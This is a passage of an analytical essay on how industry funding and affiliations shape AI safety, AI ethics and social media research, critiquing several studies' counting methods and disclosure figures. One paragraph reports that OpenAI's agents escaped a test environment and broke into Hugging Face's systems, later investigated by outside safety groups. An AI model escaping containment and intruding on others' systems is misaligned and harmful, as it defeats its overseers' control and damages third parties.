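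These totals are missing one of OpenAI's best-known papers, which describes how to train a language model to follow instructions by using people's ratings of its answers. Strauss and colleagues note in a footnote that the paper has 13,000 citations, but their data contain only an earlier version with no citations recorded. Including the 13,000 citations would raise OpenAI's total of 17,709 by almost three-quarters and the companies' total by about 11%.

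The omission therefore makes the companies' lead look smaller than it is. The totals also depend heavily on a few famous papers, since the omitted paper has about as many citations as all the University of Washington papers in the data combined. Strauss and colleagues give totals and averages but no medians, so the typical company paper may have a much smaller advantage.

They also estimated a paper's chance of being among the 1% most cited, taking its topic into account, and report that being a company paper raises this chance from below 2% to as much as 9%. The 9% can't apply to company papers in general, because the top 1% of 9,439 papers is about 94 papers, and even if companies had written all of them, that would be less than 4% of the companies' 2,540 papers before fractional counting. The figure presumably describes the topic where companies did best.

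### Alignment, testing and bias

Most of the companies' citations come from research on alignment, which means making a model behave as people intend, and on testing and evaluation. Company output in both categories has grown quickly. Ethics and bias research accounts for a much larger share of the universities' citations than of the companies'.

Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies concentrate on "pre-deployment" research, which studies models in the laboratory, and neglect what happens once people use them. This conclusion partly results from how they defined their categories. The full name of one category is "Alignment (Pre-Deployment)", so every paper in it counts as pre-deployment research. It includes several well-cited papers on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even though Strauss and colleagues define post-deployment risks to include sycophancy.

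The researchers used two language models to examine the testing category more closely and estimated that 15–35% of its papers dealt substantively with AI in use, with little difference between companies and universities. The category also includes ordinary performance benchmarks, so some of the companies' 16% may have little to do with safety. There is good evidence that companies concentrate on alignment and testing, but weaker evidence that they ignore products in use.

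Strauss and colleagues also overstate their claim about bias in places. In their summary of findings, they write that ethics and bias research "now only receives attention from academic researchers", but in the main text they describe it as far more prominent in universities. The charts omit the number for any institution with fewer than ten papers in a category, so they can't show that companies have stopped this research. Strauss and colleagues also note that companies increasingly treat bias as a matter of a model's personality, to be fixed before release, and the software could easily have classified such papers as alignment.

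### Medicine, misinformation and behaviour

Because a single label may not show a paper's subject, Strauss and colleagues also searched titles and abstracts for words linked to eight high-risk areas. The table shows three of these areas, and accuracy, which had a different result. The percentages are shares of all the generative AI papers each group published, including those unrelated to safety.

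| Area | University papers | Company papers |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 53 (1.5%) | 9 (0.6%) |
| Misinformation | 53 (1.5%) | 8 (0.5%) |
| Behaviour, such as persuasion and sycophancy | 16 (0.4%) | 6 (0.4%) |
| Accuracy, such as false statements and coding errors | 28 (0.8%) | 24 (1.6%) |
| All eight areas | 217 (6%) | 67 (4%) |

The researchers write that companies "severely neglect" these risks, but universities are only two percentage points higher. The gap is large for medicine and misinformation, where universities published about six times as many papers as companies on each topic, compared with 2.3 times as many on generative AI overall. In their text, the researchers give the gap as "3 or 5 times" and mention 57 medical papers where their table has 53, so they understate their own case.

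The two groups' shares are about the same for behaviour. The companies' share is twice as large for accuracy, even though the abstract lists hallucinations (false statements that models present as fact) among the areas with significant gaps. Companies also have slightly higher shares for disclosure and copyright, but with only seven and two papers respectively.

The keyword lists are crude. The published medical terms are "hospital", "health insurance" and "clinician", so a paper on diagnosing patients could easily contain none of them. The finance terms are "finance" and "financial", and the behaviour search would match a paper containing the phrase "persuasive evidence". Only 26% of the medical papers counted as safety research. Many of the others may describe ways to use AI in hospitals, and several of the six universities have medical schools, while the companies do not. The table therefore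 shows how often each group wrote about medicine, not how often it studied medical risks.

Strauss and colleagues found no papers from either AI companies or universities on addiction to chatbots or the risks of forming relationships with them. By then, Character.AI, whose users talk to invented personalities, already faced lawsuits alleging that its bots had encouraged teenagers to harm themselves.

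### What three companies published by mid-2024

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024), an earlier count, shows in more detail what companies mean by safety. It covers papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024 that could help prevent large-scale accidents or misuse. A paper qualified if it appeared on a company's website or if its first author worked there. The researchers sorted the 80 papers by hand and used a language model as a check.

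| Area | Papers |
|---|---|
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | 19 |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities or tendencies | 9 |
| Tendencies to seek power | 3 |
| Honesty | 3 |
| New designs that are safe from the start | 2 |
| Removing dangerous abilities | 2 |
| Models built to misbehave, for study | 1 |
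| Interactions between several AI systems | 0 |
| Limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do | 0 |

These are the corrected figures. An error in the researchers' code wrongly excluded some papers from the first version. The text still credits Anthropic with 12 of 17 interpretability papers, apparently a leftover from that version, since the final count is 19.

Delaney and colleagues also asked how much each kind of research improves a company's reputation, helps it meet regulations and makes its products more useful. Human feedback helps with all three. It makes chatbots less likely to offend people and much more helpful, which is why customers want them. Research on power-seeking benefits companies less, because a model that avoids gaining resources or pursuing goals persistently may also be worse at running a supply chain.

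Strauss and colleagues blame companies' priorities on both commercial incentives and "x-risk" ideology, their term for a focus on the chance that AI could cause a catastrophe for humanity. They leave open which matters more, but the paper counts offer some evidence. If fear of catastrophe were the main influence, one would expect more than three papers on power-seeking, which is central to that fear. The 31 papers on human feedback fit the commercial explanation better. Interpretability fits it less well, since customers rarely notice it, and Delaney and colleagues suggest that Anthropic's large share may reflect the company's own values and history.

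Strauss and colleagues write that their results broadly confirm this earlier count, but they reused its data for Anthropic and OpenAI, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it sounds. Delaney and colleagues left out most work on bias and had no universities for comparison, so their count can't show that companies neglect bias or that universities do more.

### How the definition reverses the result

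Safety and reliability research makes up a larger share of company output than of university output, while for responsible AI research, which Ahmed and colleagues measured at 1,771 firms, the reverse is true. A made-up example shows how both can hold for the same papers. A company and a university each publish 100 papers on generative AI:

| Subject | Company | University |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment and testing | 12 | 5 |
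| Privacy and security | 3 | 3 |
| Ethics and bias | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 16 | 12 |

The company does more research than the university across all three subjects combined, but the university does four times as much on ethics and bias. Both comparisons are accurate, and a headline about companies' commitment to "responsible" or "safe" AI could use either.

The two studies probably differ for reasons besides the definition. Ahmed and colleagues covered a much wider range of companies and a mostly earlier period, while Strauss and colleagues chose five companies whose main AI products need alignment work to sell. Comparing topics within Strauss and colleagues' data gives better evidence that the definition matters, because the companies, years and counting rules stay the same. Companies still lead on alignment there, while universities lead on ethics and bias.

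The 16% doesn't measure how much companies care about safety. Delaney and colleagues point out that no clear boundary separates safety research from research that makes models more capable, and training on human feedback began as a safety technique before it became part of making a good product. A university group that studies bias has no product to improve, so its work rarely serves both purposes.

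### Research that stays inside

Companies may also do safety research without publishing it. Delaney and colleagues say that a paper can help competitors, give foreign governments useful information, or show attackers how to get round a safeguard, and that sometimes nobody wants to spend the time writing one. They expect robustness research to be the most likely to go unpublished, because much of it deals with attacks. The ten robustness papers may therefore understate the companies' effort more than the 19 interpretability papers do.

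Some evidence suggests that companies have become more secretive. Strauss and colleagues found that Google's output of generative AI papers fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, and they cite a Financial Times report that Google DeepMind had slowed its research releases to protect its competitive position. But output also fell at Microsoft, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley and Washington. Universities have much less reason to keep results secret, so part of the fall probably has another cause, such as delays in adding recent papers to OpenAlex. The figures also cover all generative AI papers, so the number of safety papers may not have fallen by the same proportion.

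### Company money and access for outsiders

Like other counts of affiliations, both counts miss company grants to outside researchers. OpenAI has offered such grants since 2023 for work on keeping "superhuman AI systems" safe, according to a position paper by AlgorithmWatch, a group that studies how algorithms affect society.

Strauss and colleagues' comparison does not include non-profit research groups as institutions, though they do a good deal of safety research and some have companies as clients. Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, publishes a list of its paid projects, including model evaluations for xAI in 2025, a small pilot for Anthropic in 2024, and work for OpenAI on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical ability. A program that searches for authors' employers would miss these ties because it would find only "Epoch AI".

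Access to models and data can matter as much as money. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI asked two non-profits, Redwood Research and METR, to analyse the incident. TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant* reports that Redwood's chief scientist and two METR researchers spent six days on OpenAI's premises.

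This work required OpenAI's cooperation, and the public benefits from the results. But OpenAI decided whom to invite, and investigators who hope to be invited again have a reason to stay on good terms with the company. Delaney and colleagues similarly argue that paid evaluators may design easier tests if companies prefer to hire people who do. No study in this field has counted access as a company tie, partly because papers have no standard place to declare it. Strauss and colleagues add that academic partnerships with AI companies typically limit access tightly and require the company to approve publication. The approval requirement gives a company more direct control over a paper than an ordinary research grant would.

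Researchers without such arrangements often get very little access. In October 2026, the Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *State of Independent Technology Research 2026* reported that 72% of the independent AI researchers it surveyed saw a lack of transparency from AI developers as a major barrier to their work. The survey covered the coalition's own members, who do not take money from Big Tech. They are probably more critical of the companies than most academics and less likely to have a partnership with one, so the 72% shouldn't be applied to AI researchers in general. The result does suggest that researchers who refuse company money get less access.

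Strauss and colleagues propose a system of graded access to records of how deployed models behave. Approved academics would see limited samples, accredited auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Access would depend less on a company's goodwill, since the company would no longer choose who receives it. The system would also need to give companies legal protection, because their records could be used against them in court.

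### Donors with stakes in AI companies

Redwood Research has a less obvious kind of tie through its funding. In November 2025 it received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, a large grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. The grant covers AI control, or limiting the harm that an untrustworthy model can do. The three companies in Delaney and colleagues' count had published nothing on it by July 2024, so the grant is a fair example of philanthropy filling a gap.

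Most of the $7 billion that Coefficient has given away came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic and once had a non-voting seat on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes a November 2026 New York Times report that his stake was expected to be worth billions. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (Coefficient's former name) with the couple, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021 and later joined Anthropic (Fortune, 2025).

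When Redwood investigated OpenAI, Redwood's largest known grant came from a foundation whose main donor, Moskovitz, had a stake in Anthropic, OpenAI's chief rival. OpenAI had invited Redwood, so it evidently did not consider this disqualifying. A donor with shares in Anthropic might gain from findings that embarrass OpenAI, but could lose from findings that make all advanced AI look dangerous. Moskovitz has said publicly that Anthropic and AI in general are advancing too fast for society to control, which one would not expect from someone protecting an investment.

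Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that "we're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation". He argued that outside safety groups like Redwood would not exist without philanthropy, that governments move too slowly to fill the gap, and that companies shouldn't regulate themselves. These are good reasons to fund the work, but the source of the money still needs to be declared.

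Every counting rule used so far would miss this tie, because neither Redwood nor Coefficient is a company. Gnewuch and Ruas, for example, would classify a paper that lists Coefficient as a funder as having non-profit funding.

Such ties could soon become much more common. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and its seven co-founders have said they will give away 80% of their shares. That commitment was worth $112 billion at the initial share price, according to Pollard's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026). An earlier estimate in Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* was $37.8 billion, which shows how much the sum depends on the company's value. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) announces a separate fund with 5% of the company's shares, subject to stockholders'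 approval. Those shares would be worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation.

Nobody has said how much of this will go to safety research. The donors' interests range from global health to animal welfare, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. But safety research is a small field, and even 1% of the founders' pledge would be more than $1 billion. TNW points out that if AI shares fell sharply, the budget for checking AI companies would also shrink, perhaps just when the checks mattered most.

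Critics also think that these donors influence which risks get attention. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research says that funders close to Silicon Valley increasingly dominate the field and prefer to fund research on distant catastrophes over research on present harms such as biased decisions and disinformation. Its evidence is researchers' accounts, and it is itself seeking money to study present harms. It also says that US government bodies have cut grants and that other foundations fear political retaliation. Any growth in Silicon Valley donors' share of funding could therefore be due as much to other funders leaving as to these donors crowding them out.

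Critics have raised the same concern about the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The panel has 40 members, and the UN's *Panel Members* page lists the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa as co-chairs. In July 2026, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues complained in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had named its funders (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) but had not published the amounts, the conditions or any declarations of members' interests. They stressed that this was "not evidence of capture". They also noted that other scientific bodies disclose more, such as the European Medicines Agency, which has a searchable database of its experts' declarations.

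In September, the journalist Nafeez Ahmed (2026) reported in *UN Acknowledges ‘Conflicts’ of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. Such ties are a good reason to publish members' declarations of interest, but they don't show that the donors affected the panel's findings. Tucker and colleagues had raised a more specific concern, that the panel's emphasis on catastrophic risk matched the research agendas of some of its best-known members. That emphasis could reflect donors' preferences, but it could equally reflect the views that got those members appointed.

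Tracing donors also has a practical limit because the links soon reach almost everyone. The Omidyar Network, founded by the creator of eBay, helped fund Strauss and colleagues' study and has given grants to Tech Policy Press, which published Tucker and colleagues' criticism of the panel. Counting all of these as industry ties would group critics with companies' grantees. A more useful count would record how much a donor gave, the gift's share of the recipient's budget, and whether the donor still owned part of a company that the research could affect.

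## Undisclosed ties in social media research

The most thorough search for undisclosed company ties in research on technology's harms covers social media, not AI ethics or safety. In January 2026, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues posted a preprint on social media papers in leading scientific journals. About half the papers had an author with a recent company tie, and most of those papers did not mention it. These proportions don't apply to AI research, but the study is still relevant because Meta, Google and Microsoft, three of the four companies it covers, also fund research on AI. The researchers also tested how much company funding the usual public sources miss.

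### How they looked for ties

The researchers searched OpenAlex for papers in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, including *Science Advances* and *Nature Human Behaviour*. The title or abstract had to mention social media or one of six platforms, such as Facebook or YouTube. They then narrowed the results to a core group using bibliographic coupling, which links two papers when they cite the same earlier work. This left 295 articles by 1,210 authors. By November 2025, these articles had more than 53,000 citations and mentions in 745 policy documents.

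For each author, they looked for every year in which the person had worked for, received funding from, or worked with employees of Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found these ties in OpenAlex and in companies' announcements of grants and fellowships, then checked every funding and employment tie by hand against a source other than OpenAlex. The larger counts of AI papers used software to match company names and did not include this check.

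A paper had a "disclosable tie" if at least one author's tie fell within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years. This rule is much narrower than the Abdallas', which covered an author's whole career.

Failing to disclose a tie that the study counted does not always break a journal's rules. Under Springer's policy, *Competing Interests*, authors should disclose interests "directly or indirectly related to the work" from the three years before the work began, and older ones that could reasonably seem to have influenced it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues counted any recent tie to any of the four companies, regardless of its purpose. They argue that a study of one platform also affects its competitors. That is convincing when a researcher with a Google grant writes about Facebook, but less so when someone who studies Twitter once wrote a paper with a Microsoft researcher on an unrelated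 problem. Joint work was the most common kind of tie, so a stricter test of relevance could noticeably lower the total.

### Half the papers, a fifth of the authors

| Group | Share | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Papers with a company employee among the authors | 8% | 5–12% |
| Papers that declare a competing interest | 13% | 10–17% |
| Papers with a company link visible anywhere in the text | 20% | 15–25% |
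| Papers with a disclosable tie | 49% | 43–55% |
| Papers declaring no competing interests that had a disclosable tie | 42% | 36–49% |
| Authors with a disclosable tie | 21% | 19–23% |

Company links appeared in the affiliations, acknowledgements or competing-interest statements of 20% of the papers. The researchers found links in 49%, so roughly three in five papers with a tie did not disclose it. Of the 227 papers whose authors declared no competing interests, about 95 had a tie within the journal's disclosure period. Disclosure did not clearly improve over the years. Authors with ten years of company support were only slightly more likely to disclose than those with one year, and that difference could be due to chance.

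The researchers don't accuse these authors of hiding anything. In their 2025 essay, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues guessed that academics often think such ties have no bearing on their work. That is plausible, given how loosely journals define a relevant interest.

Most authors had no ties. The share of papers with ties is more than twice the share of authors with ties because a paper counts as linked if even one of its authors has a tie. Meta had ties to 14% of authors, Google to 8%, Microsoft to 6% and X to 1%.

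A small group received most of the support. The researchers measured it in company-years, so three years of support from both Google and Meta counts as six. The average author had 1.27 company-years, and the highest total was 33. The top tenth of authors had 79% of all company-years, or about ten each, while everyone else averaged about 0.3. The measure counts years of funding or joint work, not dollars, so a small grant counts as much as a large one of the same length.

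Authors who published often in these journals were also more likely to have company ties. Those with three or more papers in the set probably had at least one, and those with six or more almost always did. The researchers can't tell whether companies seek out prominent academics or company support helps academics become prominent. Either way, a journal looking for an experienced reviewer with no company ties would have few people to choose from.

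### Editors and reviewers

Eighty academic editors handled 167 of the papers. Of these editors, 34% (23–43%) had a disclosable tie, and they handled 35% of those papers. None of the published papers disclosed the editor's tie.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that editors were nearly twice as likely as authors to have a tie. Part of that difference is probably because they read editors' CVs but not authors'. CVs list grants that other sources miss, so reading authors' CVs too might have raised the share of authors with ties above 21%.

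Some editors also handled papers by people they had recently written with. This was true of about six papers, or 11% of those handled by editors with company ties, and of none handled by other editors. The number is small, and editors with company ties may simply have more co-authors. *Current policies governing editorial conflicts of interest are ineffective* (2023) reports that journals don't agree on which links between editors and authors count as conflicts, although recent joint work is among the links their policies mention most often. By 2020, PNAS required Academy members who chose their own reviewers to avoid anyone who had worked with the authors in the past 48 months.

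Reviewers are harder to study because journals rarely name them. The researchers found 82 named reviewers on 49 papers, and 29.9% had a tie recent enough to disclose (19.9–39.9%). The reviewers may have told the editors about these ties privately, but the published papers didn't mention them.

### Where the 80% comes from

The researchers define industrial saturation as the share of papers with at least one author, editor or reviewer who has an industry tie. They estimate it at 79.9% (74–85%).

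The estimate starts with 194 papers that had a known tie through an author or editor. For the other 101, it assumes that each paper had two anonymous reviewers, who were as likely to have a tie as the named reviewers (29.9%). The chance that neither reviewer has a tie is 0.701 × 0.701, or 49%, so the chance that at least one does is 51%.

These numbers give 83%. A result of 79.9% requires about 174 papers instead of 194. The 194 was probably calculated as 66% of all 295 papers, but the 66% applies only to the 167 with academic editors. That would be about 110 of the 167, and applying the overall author-tie rate of 49% to the other 128 adds about 63, for a total of 173. If this explanation is right, the 194 is a mistake and the final estimate follows from the method.

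Fifty-nine percent of papers have known ties. The 80% estimate assumes that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as the 82 who agreed to be named. If they had ties half as often, the estimate would be about 70%.

The number of people involved in each paper matters even more, as it did in the Abdallas' count of commentaries. If four authors, an editor and two reviewers each had an independent one-in-five chance of a company tie, there would be a 79% chance that at least one of them had a tie. About 80% of papers could therefore have a tie even if four in five people in the field had none. Bak-Coleman and colleagues write that no more than one paper in five is likely to be "independent of industry influence", but they measured ties, and a reviewer's old grant may not have influenced the paper.

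### What public records miss

Public sources revealed only 14% of the years of company funding listed on the editors' CVs. Meta accounted for 61% of the missing years and Google for 32%, although these are the two companies whose award lists the researchers searched. Meta's list covers only its open competitions, so grants it gave directly to professors would not appear there.

The 14% refers to years, not people, so multiplying every count of company funding by seven would be the wrong correction. Suppose each funded year independently had a 14% chance of leaving a public trace. A researcher with one funded year would probably go unnoticed, but a researcher with ten would have a 78% chance of appearing at least once. Public records are therefore much better at identifying researchers with long company relationships than those with short ones.

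This could also make support look more concentrated than it is, since people with one or two small grants are most likely to be missing. Joint work with company employees usually results in a published paper, which limits the error. The researchers also say that many missing years probably belong to people they had already counted, so finding those years would change the totals less than one might expect.

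Counts based on acknowledgements also miss company money that authors received for other work. A professor with a Google grant for one project has no reason to thank Google in a paper on another. Gnewuch and Ruas's figure of about 10% of AI papers could therefore be roughly right for papers but is weak evidence of how many authors had company money at the time. The remaining 90% almost certainly includes papers by many such authors, which makes any comparison between "funded" and "independent" work less clear.

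The 14% figure comes from a small group of senior academics who edit prestigious journals and post their CVs. Junior researchers may have less company funding to disclose, and AI researchers may acknowledge such funding at a different rate. Nobody seems to have repeated the check for AI ethics or safety, though it would require little more than CVs, which the Abdallas already used for their survey.

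### Misinformation and platform dynamics

Bak-Coleman and colleagues also compared company ties across topics. They sorted the papers by shared references into five groups of 31 to 82 papers, which they labelled misinformation sharing, platform dynamics, mental health, social network analysis and political behaviour. If company ties were unrelated to topic, about half the papers in each group would have one.

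Three groups fitted that expectation. Ties were more common than expected in research on misinformation sharing, which included many experiments on why people share false headlines. They were rare in research on platform dynamics, where abstracts used more terms about network structure and change.

One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research on users' mistakes to research on their own products. Coca-Cola did something similar when it funded research on how lack of exercise contributes to obesity. The result is also a little surprising, because only the companies can run experiments across a whole platform, so their collaborators are the academics best placed to study how it works.

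The researchers say they can't definitively show that company money redirected attention. Companies may have supported people who already studied users, or the support may have changed what people studied. The pattern could also come from how the researchers formed the groups. Researchers tend to cite their colleagues, so a group based on shared references may partly reflect who works together. Because a few academics have most of the company support, one prolific team with ties to Google could make the whole misinformation group look company-linked. Counting each research team once would help rule this out.

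Papers on misinformation sharing received half as many citations each as those on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, so the two topics had similar citation totals. The misinformation papers drew considerably more public attention overall. If company support did pay for the extra papers, it increased the topic's influence mainly through the number of papers published.

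The researchers compared only the papers' topics. They did not test whether papers with company ties reached conclusions more favourable to the platforms than other papers on the same topic.

### Replies and court documents

As of early December 2026, no company or funded researcher seems to have published a detailed reply to the figures, and there is no sign that journals have corrected the papers. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggested corrections but did not release their data, because doing so would identify individuals. That is a fair reason, but without the data, journals would have to repeat the search to find the papers, and critics can't check the 49%. Bak-Coleman's team disclosed their own interests, including Jevin West's place on a $50,000 Meta grant in 2018, from which he says he received no money, and Microsoft's support for the research centre where he and Carl Bergstrom work.

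Some academics have objected to the preprint privately or informally. O'Connor (2026), in *It’s now official, tech is the new tobacco*, writes that these critics often had company funding or worked with companies. She says they asked the researchers to soften their tone, called the comparison with tobacco unfair and pointed out that their friends at Meta were good people and good researchers. O'Connor is a co-author of the preprint and doesn't name the critics, so this is one side's account. In her description, they objected to the tone and the comparison but didn't dispute the counts.

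A published dispute over a related case concerns a kind of dependence that the preprint did not count. *Reply to González-Bailón et al* criticises academics who worked with Meta for relying on the company's own content classifications, which other researchers can't replicate. The published papers from the project on the 2020 US election also did not disclose that Meta had introduced 63 temporary measures against harmful content, and a full list of the authors' grants would not have revealed them. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues compare the measures to air filters fitted to a factory only while someone is measuring its pollution.

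In October 2026, a lawsuit over harm to young users produced internal documents of a kind the Abdallas did not have when they compared Big Tech with tobacco. Law360's *Meta Docs Reveal Plan To Discredit Teen-Harm Critic Haidt* reports that Meta had set a goal to "get the academic community to disavow" Jonathan Haidt, a psychologist who links social media to worsening mental health. *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?* (O'Connor, 2026) highlights less dramatic passages. Meta's lawyers resisted a long-term study of young people's well-being, and its researchers asked whether a study that "only included questions about social support/positive outcomes" would get approval. Another document describes working with the US National Academies to "greatly shape the nature of the questions".

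These passages are much better evidence of intent than any count of ties, because they show that people at Meta tried to steer research away from possible harms. They don't establish that the academics in the preprint's sample cooperated, or that the plan for the National Academies worked.

They also led to suspicion of people with no known part in the plan. Candice Odgers, a psychologist who had criticised Haidt's book in *Nature*, objected to a newspaper article that she thought implied Meta had paid her. In *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*, Odgers (2026) says that Meta does not fund her research and has never approached her about what she says in public. Another critic of Haidt, danah boyd, spent much of her career in technology companies but never at Meta, which she calls "unethical to the core" in *No one paid me to disagree with Jonathan Haidt* (2026).

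Readers therefore can't reliably infer a tie from a conclusion that suits a company, or sympathy for a particular company from a career in the industry. Bak-Coleman and colleagues suggest that independent authors replace the standard competing-interests statement with one saying explicitly that they have had no funding, joint work or employment with any social media company. Odgers had to make much the same point about Meta's money in a blog post.

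## Whether company-linked papers criticise companies less

As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have directly tested whether company-linked papers criticise companies less. Several groups have sorted AI papers by topic, but none appears to have sorted AI ethics or safety papers by critical stance, by hand or with a language model, and compared company-linked papers with the rest. *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields* (2025) examines the values computer scientists express in their abstracts and lists a comparison with funding sources as future work.

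Researchers in other fields have compared the stance of company-linked papers with that of other papers, partly because stance is easier to judge there. A review of research on sugar and obesity either finds a clear link or doesn't, and Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues note that reviewers with soda industry money were much more likely to find none. AI ethics papers seldom share a question. One might measure bias in a face recognition system, another might propose a fix, and a third might argue that nobody should sell the system. Anyone classifying them by stance would have to decide whether the second paper criticises the company or helps it.

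The available evidence therefore covers related questions, such as what authors admit about their own work and what companies do to papers before publication.

### What authors admit about their own work

The main language-processing conferences have required a section on limitations since late 2022. Thaeprasit, Kehasukcharoen and colleagues (2026), in *What Limits Us*, analysed 16,067 of these sections from papers published between 2020 and 2025. They had Google's Gemini model label each passage, eventually using 40 kinds of limitation. On a sample that people had also labelled, the model agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. (Three of the six researchers work at Google.)

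They then compared papers written entirely by staff of large companies with papers that had no such authors. Of the five kinds of limitation with the largest gaps, only limits of scope, such as testing only small models or only one language, differed significantly. These appeared in 56.6% of the company papers and 63.6% of the others. Company authors may be less frank, or they may have fewer limits of this kind to admit because companies have more computing power. The label for societal and ethical risks was not among the five.

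The company list was the Forbes Global 2000, a ranking of the world's largest public companies in every industry, so it includes banks and oil companies but leaves out privately owned AI developers. The comparison also leaves out mixed teams. Most importantly, it measures researchers' criticism of their own work, such as a Google researcher admitting to testing a method only in English, which is not criticism of Google.

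In 2020 NeurIPS required every paper to include a statement on its possible effects on society, good and bad, though authors could write that this did not apply to them. *AI Ethics Statements* (Ashurst, Hine and colleagues, 2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. Authors opted out in 11% of purely academic papers, 9% of mixed papers and 7% of purely company papers.

Company authors were therefore no more likely to avoid the question, but the 7% represents only eight of 122 papers, so the difference could easily be chance. Opting out depended much more on subject. Authors opted out in 25% of theory papers and 2% of papers on applications, so even a modest difference in what companies and universities study could produce the gap. Opting in is also weak evidence of criticism. Across all the papers, authors used synonyms of "positive" more often than synonyms of "negative", averaging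 4.6 and 3.6 per statement.

### Harm in a hundred influential papers

*The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) used human readers instead of software to analyse 100 highly cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008–09 and 2018–19. Six researchers read each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion sentence by sentence. They noted every quality the paper presented as desirable and whether it mentioned any possible harm. Pairs of readers classified 40% of the papers independently and agreed closely on whether each one mentioned harm.

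Ninety-eight of the 100 papers did not mention possible harm. One mentioned it in passing and one discussed it. The 98 included papers on identifying people in images and on swapping faces in videos. Sixty-eight papers did not mention any need in society that the work might meet. Authors praised performance in 96% of the papers and efficiency in 84%, while none mentioned justice, autonomy or respect for persons.

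Company ties grew steeply between the two periods. Birhane and colleagues used an earlier study's definition of Big Tech, which includes Google and Microsoft.

| Share of papers with | 2008–09 | 2018–19 |
|---|---|---|
| A company author | 24% | 55% |
| A Big Tech author | 13% | 47% |
| A company author or company funding | 45% | 79% |
| A Big Tech author or Big Tech funding | 21% | 66% |

The two findings together do not show that company money keeps researchers quiet about harm, because Birhane and colleagues did not compare company-linked papers with the others. Their data could hardly have shown a difference, because only two papers mentioned harm. If 62 of the 100 papers had company ties (the average of 45% and 79%), both papers that mentioned harm would come from the other 38 about one time in seven by chance alone.

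The dates are also evidence against company money being the main reason papers rarely mention harm. In 2008 and 2009, before companies became so prominent, most of the papers had no company tie, and at most two of them mentioned harm. A more likely explanation is that machine learning researchers did not expect one another to discuss harm in a technical paper. Birhane and colleagues call the growth in company ties "consistent with" the field's values. That is fair, but the same values would suit an engineering field with no company money.

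They found that keyword searches and simple software, tried on the same papers, missed subtle statements and favoured values that are easy to spot. The language model that Thaeprasit and colleagues used did much better at a similar task, so a large study of stance now looks feasible.

### The tally of Google-funded policy papers

The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc* (2017) comes closer to the question, because its 330 papers cover policies that affect Google's business. The largest group, 113 papers, is about competition law. The project included papers whether or not they supported Google. It reported that some were critical, but the "overwhelming majority" tended to support the company's legal or policy positions.

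That majority is hard to interpret because the project had no comparison group to show how often academics without Google's money took the same positions. Google replied in its blog post that many academics already shared its views on an open internet. Barbara van Schewick of Stanford, for example, wrote at least seven studies supporting net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic alike. Google also supported it, but so did many people with no link to the company.

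The project also pointed out that Google-funded papers on competition peaked in 2012, when US and European regulators were investigating the company. The timing would fit a plan to influence the regulators, but big competition cases also prompt scholars to write about competition, so papers without Google funding may have peaked that year too.

A paper made the list if even one author had received Google funding. The funding could be direct, such as a research grant, or indirect, such as a donation to the author's employer. Funding from years earlier also counted, including student policy fellowships. The Tech Transparency Project's *Google Academics Inc. Update*, published three days later, defended these rules, arguing that companies could otherwise hide their support by paying an institution instead of a professor, and that an academic who has received money once may hope for more.

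Several academics objected to the list. Daniel Solove, a law professor, had three papers on it because his co-author had won a Google award in 2011. He complained that the award did not make everything the co-author wrote afterwards sponsored research. Annemarie Bridy was listed because she was affiliated with a Stanford centre that Google funded, although the centre paid her nothing. Aaron Perzanowski said he had "never received a penny from Google", and the project replied that it had listed his papers because of his co-author. Bridy and Perzanowski (2017) responded in the *Los Angeles Times* with *Academics on Google's payroll*, in which they noted how quickly the media had picked up a story about corruption in universities.

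The project removed Bridy's two papers and another that its author had published before his Google fellowship began. It also admitted that it had wrongly said that two authors had not disclosed Google's support, and that it had linked a 2011 paper to a fellowship from 2014. The project had also missed some of Google's funding. Paul Ohm of Georgetown University, for example, pointed out that it had omitted Google's support for a privacy centre he helped to run.

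The disclosure figures also seem to contain a mistake. The project reported that authors did not disclose Google's money in 65% of cases, and in 26% "even when they were directly funded". The 26% can't be a share of the directly funded papers, which made up 54% of the list, because the total would then be only 60% even if none of the other papers had disclosed anything. It is probably a share of all 330 papers, in which case about half of the directly funded ones did not disclose the money.

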